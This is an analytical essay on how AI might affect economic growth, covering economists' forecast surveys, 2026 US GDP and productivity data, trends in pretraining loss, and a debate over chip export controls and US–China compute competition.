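Karger and colleagues also asked how much of the spread in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 came from disagreement about AI. They found that 79% of the variance, a measure of spread, came from each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a given scenario, and 16% from disagreement between economists about that growth. Another 5% came from uncertainty about which scenario would happen, and 0.3% from disagreement about how likely each one was. By this measure, the economists disagreed roughly 50 times as much over AI's economic effects as over its progress.

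Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Both could be right about the forecasts they studied. People's views on AI progress affect their growth forecasts only if they think progress matters for growth. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But the economists expected rapid progress to add only about 1 percentage point to growth by 2030, so raising its chance from 6.7% to 20% would raise expected growth by about 0.1 points.

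The paper uses an invented example to show how the result could change. Two forecasters expect growth of 8% and 6% if progress is rapid, and both expect a little over 2% otherwise. Differences between the scenarios account for 89% of the variance. A dispute between Acemoglu and the head of an AI company may be more like this example than like the survey.

The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so two economists who assumed it could have imagined very different AI. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that some apparent disagreement about economics may really be about AI, but they think the effect is small, based on the written explanations.

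### The proposed tax on compute

The researchers also asked about a tax on compute, which would charge heavy AI users $50 per megawatt-hour of electricity above a threshold and return the money to consumers. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, reports that 45.9% of economists opposed the tax. The median economist expected it to have no effect on growth in 2030, even if AI progress was rapid.

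A tax this small would probably have little effect. The world's AI chips drew about 10 gigawatts in early 2026. If all of them ran all year and were taxed, the tax would raise about $4.4 billion, roughly 1% of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent on capital investment in 2025. The economists' answer therefore gives little guidance about policies that would sharply cut the supply of compute, such as export controls or limits on training runs.

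### What AI company leaders expect

Forecasts from inside AI companies are much higher. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says AI could raise growth to 10–15% a year. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas has told people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100% a year. Elon Musk endorsed Douglas's remark.

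If growth would otherwise be 2%, Amodei's range means 8 to 13 points of extra growth, well above most task-based estimates. Of the scenarios Anthropic's own economists published, only the extreme one has growth that high. But his view isn't unusual among AI specialists who assume rapid progress. In the Karger survey, a quarter of the AI experts expected growth of at least 10% in the late 2040s under that assumption.

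Company leaders have seen unreleased models, so they may well know more than economists about what AI will soon be able to do. But that gives them no special insight into how fast hospitals or construction firms will change. Moll and Imas suspect that people at AI companies assume the whole economy will change as quickly as their own workplaces, and add that wishful thinking may also play a part.

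Moll and Imas think an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening, but that economic growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. They point out that even this would be a lot, since growth of 4.7% a year doubles output in 15 years.

They argue that double-digit growth would require several things at once. Automation would have to be fast and reach the whole economy, and AI would have to speed up research enormously. People would have to keep spending heavily on what machines make, instead of shifting to land or personal services. Firms would need customers for the extra output, and AI-driven cyberattacks would have to do little damage.

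The list may be too demanding. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% even though faster research contributes very little. A few years of rapid automation could raise growth to that level without an explosion in research, though keeping it there for decades might require one.

Moll has bet that US output per person will not grow by 15% in any year through 2033. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that the bet measures growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession wouldn't be enough. The economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against such a year. At those odds, betting on fast growth makes money on average if the chance of such a year is above 20%. The 15% threshold is at the top of Amodei's range, though, so if growth were 12% for several years, that would support his forecast,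 but anyone who had bet on fast growth would still lose.

### How the scenarios compare with AI in December 2026

In programming, AI has already passed the slow scenario. METR's time horizon, the length of task at which AI succeeds half the time, was 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025, according to the survey materials. If it kept doubling every 131 days, it would have reached about 30 hours by December 2026. The strongest models now often finish jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The moderate scenario requires success on almost all jobs of up to five days, a much higher standard than succeeding half the time.

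AI has progressed faster in mathematics. Moll and Imas cite OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, as evidence that AI's abilities are exploding. Work like this fits the rapid scenario's description of research, four years before the survey's date. The AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, which would put another part of the rapid scenario about three years early.

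None of this tests the physical half of the scenarios, which includes robots that can fix plumbing in an unfamiliar house. Respondents who departed from the scenario descriptions mostly expected AI to advance faster in cognitive work than in robotics. In 2030, experts might therefore judge that programming and research fit one scenario and household robots fit another.

A 14% chance of rapid progress now looks too low for cognitive work. Opinions may already have been shifting before the survey ended. In February 2026, researchers asked another panel some of the same questions. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% for the median economist in the main survey. That panel's median growth forecast was still 2.5%.

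Even if the economists were certain that AI progress would be rapid, they would still forecast much lower growth than Amodei. For 2025 to 2029, they expected growth of 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. Their overall forecast of 2.5% is the average of these, weighted by the probability they gave each scenario, so certainty of rapid progress would add only 0.8 percentage points. Most of the gap with Amodei comes from how much growth they expect highly capable AI to produce.

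### What surveys can show about growth that has never happened

Nobody has a track record of forecasting growth rates that no rich country has sustained. Superforecasters earned their reputations mainly on geopolitical questions that resolved within a few years. Their skill may carry over to forecasting the economy of 2050, but no one has been able to test this.

The lack of a precedent is a good reason to think 10% growth is unlikely, but not to rule it out. World output grew by only about 0.3% a year between 1500 and 1820, so a forecaster in 1820 who trusted that record would have dismissed the 3% growth that later became normal. Karger and colleagues think the survey form may have pulled answers toward past growth rates by displaying them prominently.

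Survey estimates of growth may depend a great deal on how researchers ask the question. In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do, how widely people would use it, how much more productive it would make them and how long displaced workers would need to find jobs. They did not ask for a growth rate. When they put the typical answers into their model, GDP came out about 10% higher in 2030 than it would be without AI, which adds more than 2 points to growth each year. The public in Karger's survey, asked about growth directly, expected total growth of only 2.4% a year.

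The two surveys took place months apart and involved different people, so the comparison is rough. Still, the gap suggests that many people don't work out what their beliefs about AI imply for growth. It is also possible that they do and the model exaggerates the effect.

Survey respondents agree more on vaguer questions, but their answers can't be converted into a growth rate. *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* survey of 94 economists, published in October 2026, in which 54% expected many or nearly all of the G20 economies to see significant gains from AI over the next decade. This result is relevant to how widely the benefits will spread, but "significant" could mean half a percentage point of growth a year or five.

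Karger and colleagues plan to check their respondents' forecasts against what happens. For 2025 to 2029, the economists' 80% interval for growth was 1.0% to 4.0% overall, and 1.2% to 5.5% if AI progress was rapid. Average growth of 3% would fall within both intervals, so it would be little evidence about the size of AI's effect on growth. An average of 8% would show that most of the economists had badly underestimated it.

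## What growth and AI progress data show

US real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). This means output rose by about 1.1% from the previous quarter, a pace that would produce 4.3% growth if it lasted a whole year.

Quarterly growth varies too much for one strong quarter to mean much. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) charts growth of 0.1% at the start of 2025, 4% in the next quarter and 0.2% at the end of that year. Growth averaged about 2.2% over the four quarters to September 2026, below the average of 3.1% since 1947 given in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). If AI had added 5 percentage points over those four quarters, the economy would have shrunk by almost 3% without it, which is hard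 to believe. The figures are consistent with AI having added 1 point or nothing.

Building AI data centers can raise GDP, and so can using AI if it helps people produce more per hour of work. Only the productivity gains could keep growth high for long.

### The effect of building data centers

Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data center, including $75 million on imported equipment. Investment rises by $100 million, but GDP rises by only $25 million, because GDP measures domestic production and statisticians subtract the imports.

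The actual proportions are close to these. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimates that Americans are spending about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centers and the computers and communications equipment inside them. He simulated the buildout in the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending was 1.3% of GDP above its 2015–2022 trend, and he assumed that 75% of the extra went on imports. In the simulation, GDP was only about 0.3% higher than it would have been without the extra spending, which works out to a little over 0.1 percentage points of growth a year since the surge began in mid-2024.

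Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that in the official third-quarter accounts, investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. Reports that AI investment drives most US growth can therefore mislead. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) gives the first official estimate of growth in computer investment, an annual rate of 37.4%, but much of that investment paid for production in other countries.

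Rising AI share prices have added about as much to GDP as the construction has, because they make households richer and so increase spending. Including this effect doubled Furman's estimate of the GDP gain to about 0.6%. He warns that the estimate comes from one model and that a fall in share prices could reverse much of the gain.

Some of the new investment has also displaced other investment. By Furman's figures, private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, points to businesses that can't find construction workers, and to computer prices, which rose at an annual rate of 13.1% after falling for years. When prices rise, spending grows faster than the amount of equipment installed.

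The AI buildout could not produce an intermediate takeoff by itself. Spending on it adds to GDP growth only while that spending is rising. If a quarter of the money stays in the country and there are no knock-on effects, spending would have to rise by 4% of GDP every year to add 1 percentage point to growth. It has recently risen by about 0.6% of GDP a year.

### Whether using AI has raised productivity

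*Productivity and Costs* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) reports that labor productivity in nonfarm business, which excludes farms and government, grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, and by 2.4% over the year. Productivity growth has averaged 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, well above the 1.5% average of 2007 to 2019 but barely above the 2.2% average since 1947.

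The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in February 2026 that AI's effect on productivity had become visible. He estimated that productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the previous decade (Ma 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). BLS had just cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, but the economy still seemed to be growing well, so each worker must have been producing more.

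Later data removed part of that evidence. Forecasters' running estimates had put fourth-quarter GDP growth at 3.7%, but the official figure is now 0.2%, which lowers output at the end of 2025 by about 0.9%. If Brynjolfsson's estimate compared the end of 2025 with the end of 2024, the correction could cut it to about 1.8%. If it compared whole-year averages, the cut would be only about 0.2 points. Either cut could be too large, because GDP includes government and the usual productivity measure doesn't. Brynjolfsson wanted several more periods of sustained growth before calling it a trend.

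His comparison with the previous decade also makes the acceleration look more recent than it was. Productivity growth had already picked up after 2019, before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve think the pickup probably reflects causes older than generative AI. They also found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, which makes it hard to see how AI could have caused a large national gain by 2025.

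Labor productivity can also rise because workers have more equipment. In July 2026, before the strong third quarter, Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told the Chinese financial outlet Yicai that gains in total factor productivity did not explain the growth of 2024 and 2025. By his calculation, total factor productivity was falling in 2026. In the same article, Furman guesses that AI has added a total of about half a percentage point to productivity since 2019. If nearly all of that came after ChatGPT's release, that is 0.1 to 0.2 points a year, close to Acemoglu's forecast.

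Some data look better for the optimists. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, whom Ma also quotes, noted that output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment there fell. BLS found that productivity at nonfinancial corporations rose 5.0% in the year to September 2026, about twice the rate for nonfarm business as a whole. Workers' share of output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947, as would happen if machines were taking over tasks. But that share was falling long before generative AI, and manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1% over the same year.

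The most reasonable reading is that AI is probably raising US productivity a little, by an amount too small to separate from everything else.

### Why a lead in AI need not be a lead in growth

Countries that industrialized early pulled far ahead of the rest of the world, a change historians call the Great Divergence. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, published by White House economists in January 2026, examines whether AI could cause a second one. It treats the effects on growth as uncertain but concludes that some countries already clearly lead in AI investment, adoption and performance.

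Furman's import figures are a reason not to use investment as a measure of growth. When an American company buys foreign chips, the investment appears in US statistics, but most of the production counts toward the GDP of the countries that make the chips and servers. Those countries can grow quickly even if their own offices and hospitals hardly use AI. A country with few data centers could gain a lot by renting AI from abroad and using it well. To see whether adoption is raising growth, economists would have to compare productivity outside the industries that supply AI.

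A second divergence could happen without spectacular growth. After a century of growing at 3% a year instead of 2%, an economy is about 2.7 times as large as it would otherwise have been. After five years it is only 5% larger, a gap that a recession could hide.

### What the fall in pretraining loss measures

The AI measurements look very different from the economic ones. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models. They found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast.

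*Pretraining* is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Loss* measures how badly it predicts. At each step the model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, averaged over the whole test:

loss = average of −ln(p)

If a model always gives the right answer a probability of 50%, its loss is 0.69. At 25%, the loss is 1.39. *Perplexity* is the same measure on another scale, e^loss. It is 2 and 4 in these cases, as if the model were choosing among two or four equally likely options. If OpenAI's figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability its models gave to the right answer used to rise by about 2% of its previous value each year and now rises by about 17%.

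Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, regards loss as the central measure of progress. He argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that later stages of training mostly harness intelligence that a model gained by learning to predict. If he is right, a faster fall in loss would mean faster progress in the intelligence that everything else AI does depends on.

The sevenfold figure may exaggerate the change, though. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had reportedly struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, just after the acceleration began, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have used chips it already had to train larger models in quick succession. If so, the earlier pace was unusually slow and the recent one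 includes catching up. Averaged over the whole period since late 2022, the fall is about 0.05 a year, roughly twice the earlier rate. The post presents this explanation as the hypothesis to beat, not as one known to be right.

Loss is also a narrow measure. OpenAI tested its models on its own code, so the result may not carry over to medical notes or legal contracts. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) notes that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and the loss of Anthropic's models has been falling too. Tests of finished models also show fast progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) bases the conclusion in its title on METR's evaluations of public models,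 and adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

A faster fall in loss doesn't have to appear in GDP. A company can lower an internal model's loss without selling anything. Before GDP rises, the company must turn the model into a product, and customers must find uses for it and produce more as a result. Loss began to fall faster only in February 2026, so normal growth in 2026 isn't evidence that the acceleration was unreal or economically unimportant. A sevenfold acceleration in the fall of loss also doesn't imply a similar acceleration in growth, because nobody has established how much output a given fall in loss produces.

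### Why growth data lag behind AI

Furman told Yicai that firms fall into three groups. Most have not yet used AI on a large scale. Some have hired people to work out how to use it but have seen little benefit so far, which lowers their measured productivity. Perhaps 10% have worked out how to use it and gained a lot. He expects firms to move into the last group over time, and thinks they could do so even if AI stopped improving.

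The second group's losses are an example of the *productivity J-curve*, in which productivity dips before it rises. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit, and it assigns five of them to reorganize its work around AI. Output falls to 95 while hours stay the same, so measured productivity drops by 5%. The reorganization is an intangible investment, which statisticians mostly don't count as output.

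If the five return to their old jobs the next year and AI makes everyone 10% more productive, output rises from 95 to 110, so measured productivity grows by almost 16%. The statistics understated the firm's progress in the first year and overstated it in the second. Brynjolfsson believes the United States is moving from the investment phase to a "harvest phase". If he is right, measured growth could temporarily exceed AI's lasting contribution.

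GDP also misses benefits that people don't pay for. If someone replaces a $200 consultation with a free chatbot, GDP can fall even if the advice is just as good. The money usually goes to something else, but GDP still leaves out much of the value of the free advice. When AI services improve at the same price, statisticians have to estimate the improvement to calculate real growth, and if they underestimate it, they underestimate growth.

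AI companies' sales are a poor measure of the missing amount. Carollo and colleagues found that developers of AI models now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's gross output, which includes sales to other businesses. GDP counts only final products, so a law firm's AI subscription adds to GDP only through what the law firm sells.

These gaps make GDP a weak measure of how much AI improves people's lives. They matter less for comparing national power, because free advice produces no income that a government can tax and spend on chips.

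### Readings that would tell the growth rates apart

How soon anyone could recognize faster growth depends on how much growth varies anyway. Suppose the economy would grow by an average of 2% a year without AI, and that growth in a typical year strays about 2 points from its average, independently of the year before. The average over n years then has a standard error of 2/√n points. Additional growth of g points stands out from ordinary variation once it is at least twice the standard error, which takes

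n = (4/g)² years

The table applies this formula, rounding up to allow for quarterly data.

| Additional growth (points) | Total growth | Output after three years, compared with no AI | Time needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% higher | About 16 years |
| 5 | 7% | 15% higher | About nine months |
| 15 | 17% | 51% higher | One quarter |

The same method takes about a year to distinguish 5 points from 1, and about one quarter to distinguish 15 from 5. These are minimum times, because growth in successive quarters isn't independent. The US economy grew by about 7% in 1984 as it recovered from a recession, and at an annual rate of over 30% in the third quarter of 2020 as businesses reopened. A safer test would be two years of 7% growth, or two or three quarters at 17%, with output already above its previous peak.

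Statisticians also revise their early estimates. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) put second-quarter GDP growth at 1.5%, and BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate)* (2026) raised it to 2.2%. For the third quarter, BEA raised GDP growth by 0.9 percentage points and BLS raised productivity growth by 1.3 points. A single release therefore isn't enough to detect an extra point of growth, but revisions of this size would hardly hide an extra 15 points.

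If AI adds 1 point to growth, choosing a baseline is as hard as measuring the growth itself. Productivity growth since 2019 is 0.8 points above its average for the previous business cycle but only 0.1 above its average since 1947. Economists still disagree about what caused the increase, even with almost seven years of data. GDP data alone won't show whether AI is adding 1 point, at least not within a decade. Industry data could help sooner, if productivity rose most in the industries and firms that used AI most and the pattern lasted through a recession.

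Raising economic growth by five percentage points would require AI to spread far beyond software. If all the additional growth came from a tenth of the economy, output there would have to grow 50 percentage points faster than before. More plausibly, large industries such as health care and finance would see productivity growth of 6% or 7%. The faster growth would also have to continue after data center spending leveled off, since a construction boom can raise growth for a year or two.

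Fifteen points would probably also require physical production to grow rapidly. Manufacturing productivity, which has grown only 0.3% a year since 2019, would have to rise sharply, and the economy would need far more electricity and many more robots. Signs of this might appear in orders for machinery and power equipment before they appeared in GDP.

These waiting times assume that the additional growth is constant from the start. If it instead started at 1 percentage point and doubled every year, it would be 1, 2 and 4 points in the first three years. The total would stand out from ordinary variation only at the end of the third year, and the fourth year would add another 8 points.

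## The strategic argument at different growth rates

Governments have to set chip policy before growth data can show how fast AI is raising output. In *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, David Manheim argues that the value of controlling chips depends on the growth rate. Two chip policy specialists replied in the comments, and he changed his mind on several points.

### Manheim's two cases

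Manheim thinks production policy would come too late for a fast takeoff that starts soon, because subsidies for chip factories and power plants produce results over a decade. A factory that a government funds today would deliver its first chips after the outcome of the takeoff was known.

In his gradual case, AI adds 1 to 5 percentage points to annual growth by 2030. That could give the West a lasting lead over China if the extra growth stayed in the West, but he doubts it would. Chips are capital, and capital moves to wherever it earns the most. A ban, like a large tax, makes chips more expensive to move but doesn't stop them. Customers can also rent computing power over the internet without moving any chips.

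On this view, growth goes to whoever uses AI. If Chinese companies are allowed to automate their factories with an American developer's agents and American companies are not, the growth happens in China, regardless of who owns the data center. Manheim concludes that the real race is to remove the rules that keep firms from using AI.

He also argued that cheap electricity could make up for poor chips. A chip that is a quarter as efficient costs no more to run if power costs a quarter as much. This is true of the electricity bill, but electricity is a small part of the total cost. The world's AI chips draw roughly 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, which comes to about $490 a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. A $25,000 chip that lasts five years costs $5,000 a year, so even free electricity would save less than a tenth of the total.

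His emphasis on adoption has better support. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), the Soviet Union got around the restrictions through smuggling, espionage and purchases through third countries, but fell behind anyway because its economy could not absorb and spread what it obtained. The article adds that the same outcome is unlikely with China, whose firms are absorbing restricted technology successfully. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that CoCom worked. The Soviet Union fell behind in both accounts, but they differ on how much the controls contributed.

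### Why ownership affects adoption

The first specialist to reply objected that Manheim had divided the future into "soon" and "late". The specialist wrote that China probably can't catch up in chip manufacturing before 2035, so controls could matter for a takeoff at any time in the next decade. An advantage gained in those years might also last beyond them. Manheim agreed that he had oversimplified and that the cases form a range.

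The specialist also argued that a country's supply of chips affects how it adopts AI. If a country has too few chips to train and run its own models, its firms must use foreign models on foreign computers, and a foreign government can cut them off. Erich Grunewald, who researches compute policy at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gave three reasons why renting compute is a poor substitute for owning it. Large developers want certainty and control over how a cluster is set up, so they build their own data centers or sign exclusive partnerships. Chinese privacy law makes some uses of foreign cloud services difficult. In a conflict, a government can also seize the data centers on its territory.

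Manheim assumed that Chinese companies could use the same American models he did. But in June 2026, Anthropic disabled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide after a US directive barred foreign nationals from using them, as 3OHA's *Export controls on strategic computing* (2026) describes. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* treats the restriction as a sign that export controls, which had already spread from chips to cloud computing, now reach AI models themselves. The episode supports both the specialist's point that foreign users can lose access and Manheim's view that access to AI matters more than where the chips are.

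### Compute as a stock of AI workers

The specialist's case for imperfect controls is that a country with ten times the compute can run ten times as many AI agents. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap—but America's Real Advantage Lies Elsewhere* (2025) makes the same argument by treating AI systems as virtual employees. Their number is a simple ratio:

AI workers = compute available for running AI / compute each worker needs

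If two countries' models are equally good and efficient, the country with more compute can run more AI workers. RAND therefore considers it a mistake to judge export controls by whether China can match the best American model. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make many units or try many designs. Likewise, China can put enough chips into one training run to build a competitive model and still have too few to use it across the economy.

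The tenfold figure is probably too high. The chart in RAND's own commentary gives the United States 77% of the compute and China 12%, a ratio of about 6 to 1. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates 14.3 million AI accelerators for the United States and 4.6 million for China at the end of 2025, a ratio of about 3 to 1, but American chips are better, so the gap in compute is larger. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports that two independent estimates put China's compute at roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but describes that figure as reliable only to within a factor of ten.

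The ratio can also change quickly. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* notes that Chinese companies have reportedly ordered more than 2 million of Nvidia's H200 chips. An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, so filling the whole order would add about 70% to ChinaTalk's estimate and shrink a lead of 5 to 1 to about 3 to 1.

Ten times as many AI workers don't produce ten times the output either, because of the weak links described earlier. Suppose AI does a share s of tasks in each of two countries and people do the rest. The countries are identical except that the leader has ten times as many AI workers on every task AI does. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, the leader's output is 1 / (s/10 + 1 − s) times the rival's.

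| Share of tasks AI does | Leader's output compared with rival's | Leader's additional growth if the gap opens over ten years (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1 |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 6 |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 18 |

If the compute lead were fivefold, the figure in the middle row would fall only from 1.8 to 1.7. The share of work that AI does therefore matters more than the exact size of the lead. When AI does a tenth of the work, even an enormous compute advantage produces only a small economic advantage.

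The specialist thinks a compute lead of two or three years could also reinforce itself through better chip design software, data center cooling and materials. Formal models of competing economies are needed to assess whether such feedback would outpace diffusion.

### The comparison with oil

Grunewald had compared compute to oil in IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, published before the exchange. Both are scarce, come from a few suppliers, and are valuable to armies as well as economies, and governments can control both. Oil gave the Allies a major advantage in the Second World War, and the United States cut off Japan's supply in 1941. American diplomats have since adopted the comparison. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil, War in the Gulf Significantly Raises the Stakes* quotes a State Department declaration that the 21st century "runs on compute and the minerals that feed it."

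Manheim and the specialist drew different lessons from oil. Manheim cited sanctions on Russia as an example of a ban that failed to stop trade. The specialist replied that Russia had to sell its oil for $15 to $20 a barrel less than the world price in 2024 and 2025, so the sanctions hurt Russia even though they didn't stop the trade. Manheim then argued that the long-term winners from oil were the countries that used it to build industry, not the ones that pumped it. Grunewald answered that wartime armies needed fuel regardless of its effect on economic growth.

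Manheim's point about users is a good reason to doubt that hosting data centers makes a country powerful. In *Datacenter Delusions*, Leicht raises this doubt about the United Arab Emirates, asking whether it or any other country can become an "AI oil state".

A country burns its oil, so an oil embargo hurts as soon as its reserves run out. Chips keep working for years, so a chip embargo mainly stops the country's stock from growing. This does severe harm while everyone else is building quickly, so the timing of controls matters. If the leader's stock triples each year and the rival's stays fixed, a 5 to 1 lead becomes 45 to 1 in two years. If the leader's stock grows by only 20% a year, the lead reaches about 7 to 1 over the same period.

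Unlike oil deposits, advanced chips are something a country can learn to make, and an embargo gives it a strong reason to try. The Japanese example also suggests that an embargo can provoke war, since Japan attacked the United States about four months after losing its oil supply.

### What Manheim conceded

Grunewald persuaded Manheim that export controls on finished chips would probably matter. Manheim accepted that these controls could affect Chinese AI within about two years, and that renting chips is much less like owning them than he had assumed. He also came to think that where chips are made matters somewhat. Buyers can't reliably check a finished chip for hidden backdoors, so American and Chinese companies will want different suppliers.

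He did not accept that policies to move chip production would matter much. If takeoff was two to six years away, he expected Chinese companies to get around embargoes by smuggling or leasing through proxies. He also argued that investors' willingness to pay determines who gets the most compute.

Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese laboratories are short of compute because of limited capital as well as export controls, which gives that last argument some support. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. But the reported H200 orders suggest that Chinese companies would buy many more chips if they could, so money is unlikely to be the only limit.

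Manheim and Grunewald still disagreed about the 2030s. Manheim expected Chinese investment to overwhelm Western production after 2035. Grunewald cited an industry estimate that China would spend $38 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2025, against about $70 billion for the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan together. He also pointed out that SMEE, a Chinese lithography company founded 23 years earlier, still hadn't produced an immersion machine, which is much simpler than the EUV machines China can't buy.

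### The cost to cooperation

Manheim's remaining objection is that fights over hardware make it harder for countries to cooperate against loss of control. He thinks that if takeoff is very fast, this makes controls do more harm than good, even if they work.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, alesziegler argues that compute controls could make it harder to reach an agreement to pause AI development. China is unlikely to agree to stay permanently behind, so an agreement would probably have to leave both countries with equal capabilities. The larger the American lead, the more the United States would have to give up. alesziegler suggests this may be why the superpowers signed nuclear arms treaties only after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

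Wildeford, who works on export control policy, argues that a lead makes agreement more likely, because China would accept a mutual pause only if it were otherwise losing the race. The controls have been in place since 2022, so they have already done most of their diplomatic damage, and lifting them would not restore trust. Grunewald is less sure that controls make a pause more likely, but doubts that easing them unilaterally would help much. He thinks a pause is unlikely anyway. Without one, a lead would give the United States some slack that it could use to work on safety, though it would not have to.

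Controls work as leverage only if the United States is willing to lift them as part of a deal, and a government that wants a permanent lead can't credibly offer that. The proposal Grunewald was responding to addresses this problem by negotiating first and imposing controls explicitly as the penalty for refusing an international framework. China has leverage too. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) attributes Washington's recent détente on technology partly to Beijing's export controls on rare earths.

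None of these writers has much direct evidence about how either government would respond. The objection is strongest when takeoff is fast, because a failure to cooperate would leave little time to try again. At 1 to 5 percentage points of additional growth, governments would have years to repair relations.

### How quickly a growth lead builds

Manheim's claim that diffusion will outpace divergence depends on how long divergence takes. Suppose two economies start at the same size, the rival grows at 2% a year, and AI adds g percentage points to the leader's growth. The leader becomes twice as large as the rival after

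ln 2 / ln((1.02 + g/100) / 1.02) years

The last column of the table assumes that half of the additional growth spreads to the rival from the start.

| Additional growth (points) | Leader's size advantage after five years | Years until leader is twice as large | Years if half the gain reaches the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 71 | 142 |
| 5 | 27% | 14.5 | 29 |
| 10 | 60% | 7.4 | 15 |
| 28 | 236% | 2.9 | 6 |

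Diffusion may also be delayed but complete, in which case the leader's advantage stops widening once the rival starts growing as fast. A three-year delay limits the advantage to 3% if AI adds 1 percentage point to growth, 15% at 5 points, 32% at 10 points, and 107% at 28 points. At 5 points of additional growth, the leader would have to keep the rival from benefiting at all for 14.5 years to become twice as large as the rival. Manheim's conclusion about the gradual case holds unless controls can cause a delay that long.

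China's economy has recently grown by about 5% a year on official figures, which makes it harder for the United States to outgrow. If China kept growing at 5% and AI raised American growth from 2% to 7%, the United States would need 37 years to double its size relative to China. If AI raised American growth only to 3%, the American economy would still shrink relative to China's.

Even a twofold economic advantage need not be decisive. The American economy was more than twice as large as the Soviet one for most of the Cold War, but the Soviet Union stayed a military rival by spending a bigger share of its income on weapons. If both countries in the table spent 3% of output on their armed forces, the rival could offset five years of a 5-point growth gap by raising its share to 3.8%. After five years of a 28-point gap, it would need to spend about 10%.

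### Which controls can act in time

Manheim and Grunewald agreed that the relevant deadline is the start of takeoff, since a control that works only after that may be too late. Grunewald estimates that chip controls have effects far sooner than equipment controls.

| Policy | Time until it affects AI systems | Main steps |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on finished chips | 1 to 2 years | 6–12 months to buy and install chips, then 6–18 months to develop a model |
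| Controls on memory and chip design software | Probably between 1 and 5 years | Chipmakers run short before developers do |
| Controls on chipmaking equipment | About 5 years | Chip output falls first, and AI models feel the effect 1–2 years later |
| New chip factories | 3 to 7 years | 2–5 years to build, then 1–2 years to install chips and develop models |

Chip controls can affect the running of existing models even sooner, because no one has to train a model first. The time needed to build factories is the most disputed. Grunewald puts construction at two to three years in Taiwan and four in Arizona. Manheim puts Arizona at five because he counts from May 2020, when TSMC announced the plant. Restrictions on access to models take effect fastest, since a developer can switch off a model remotely.

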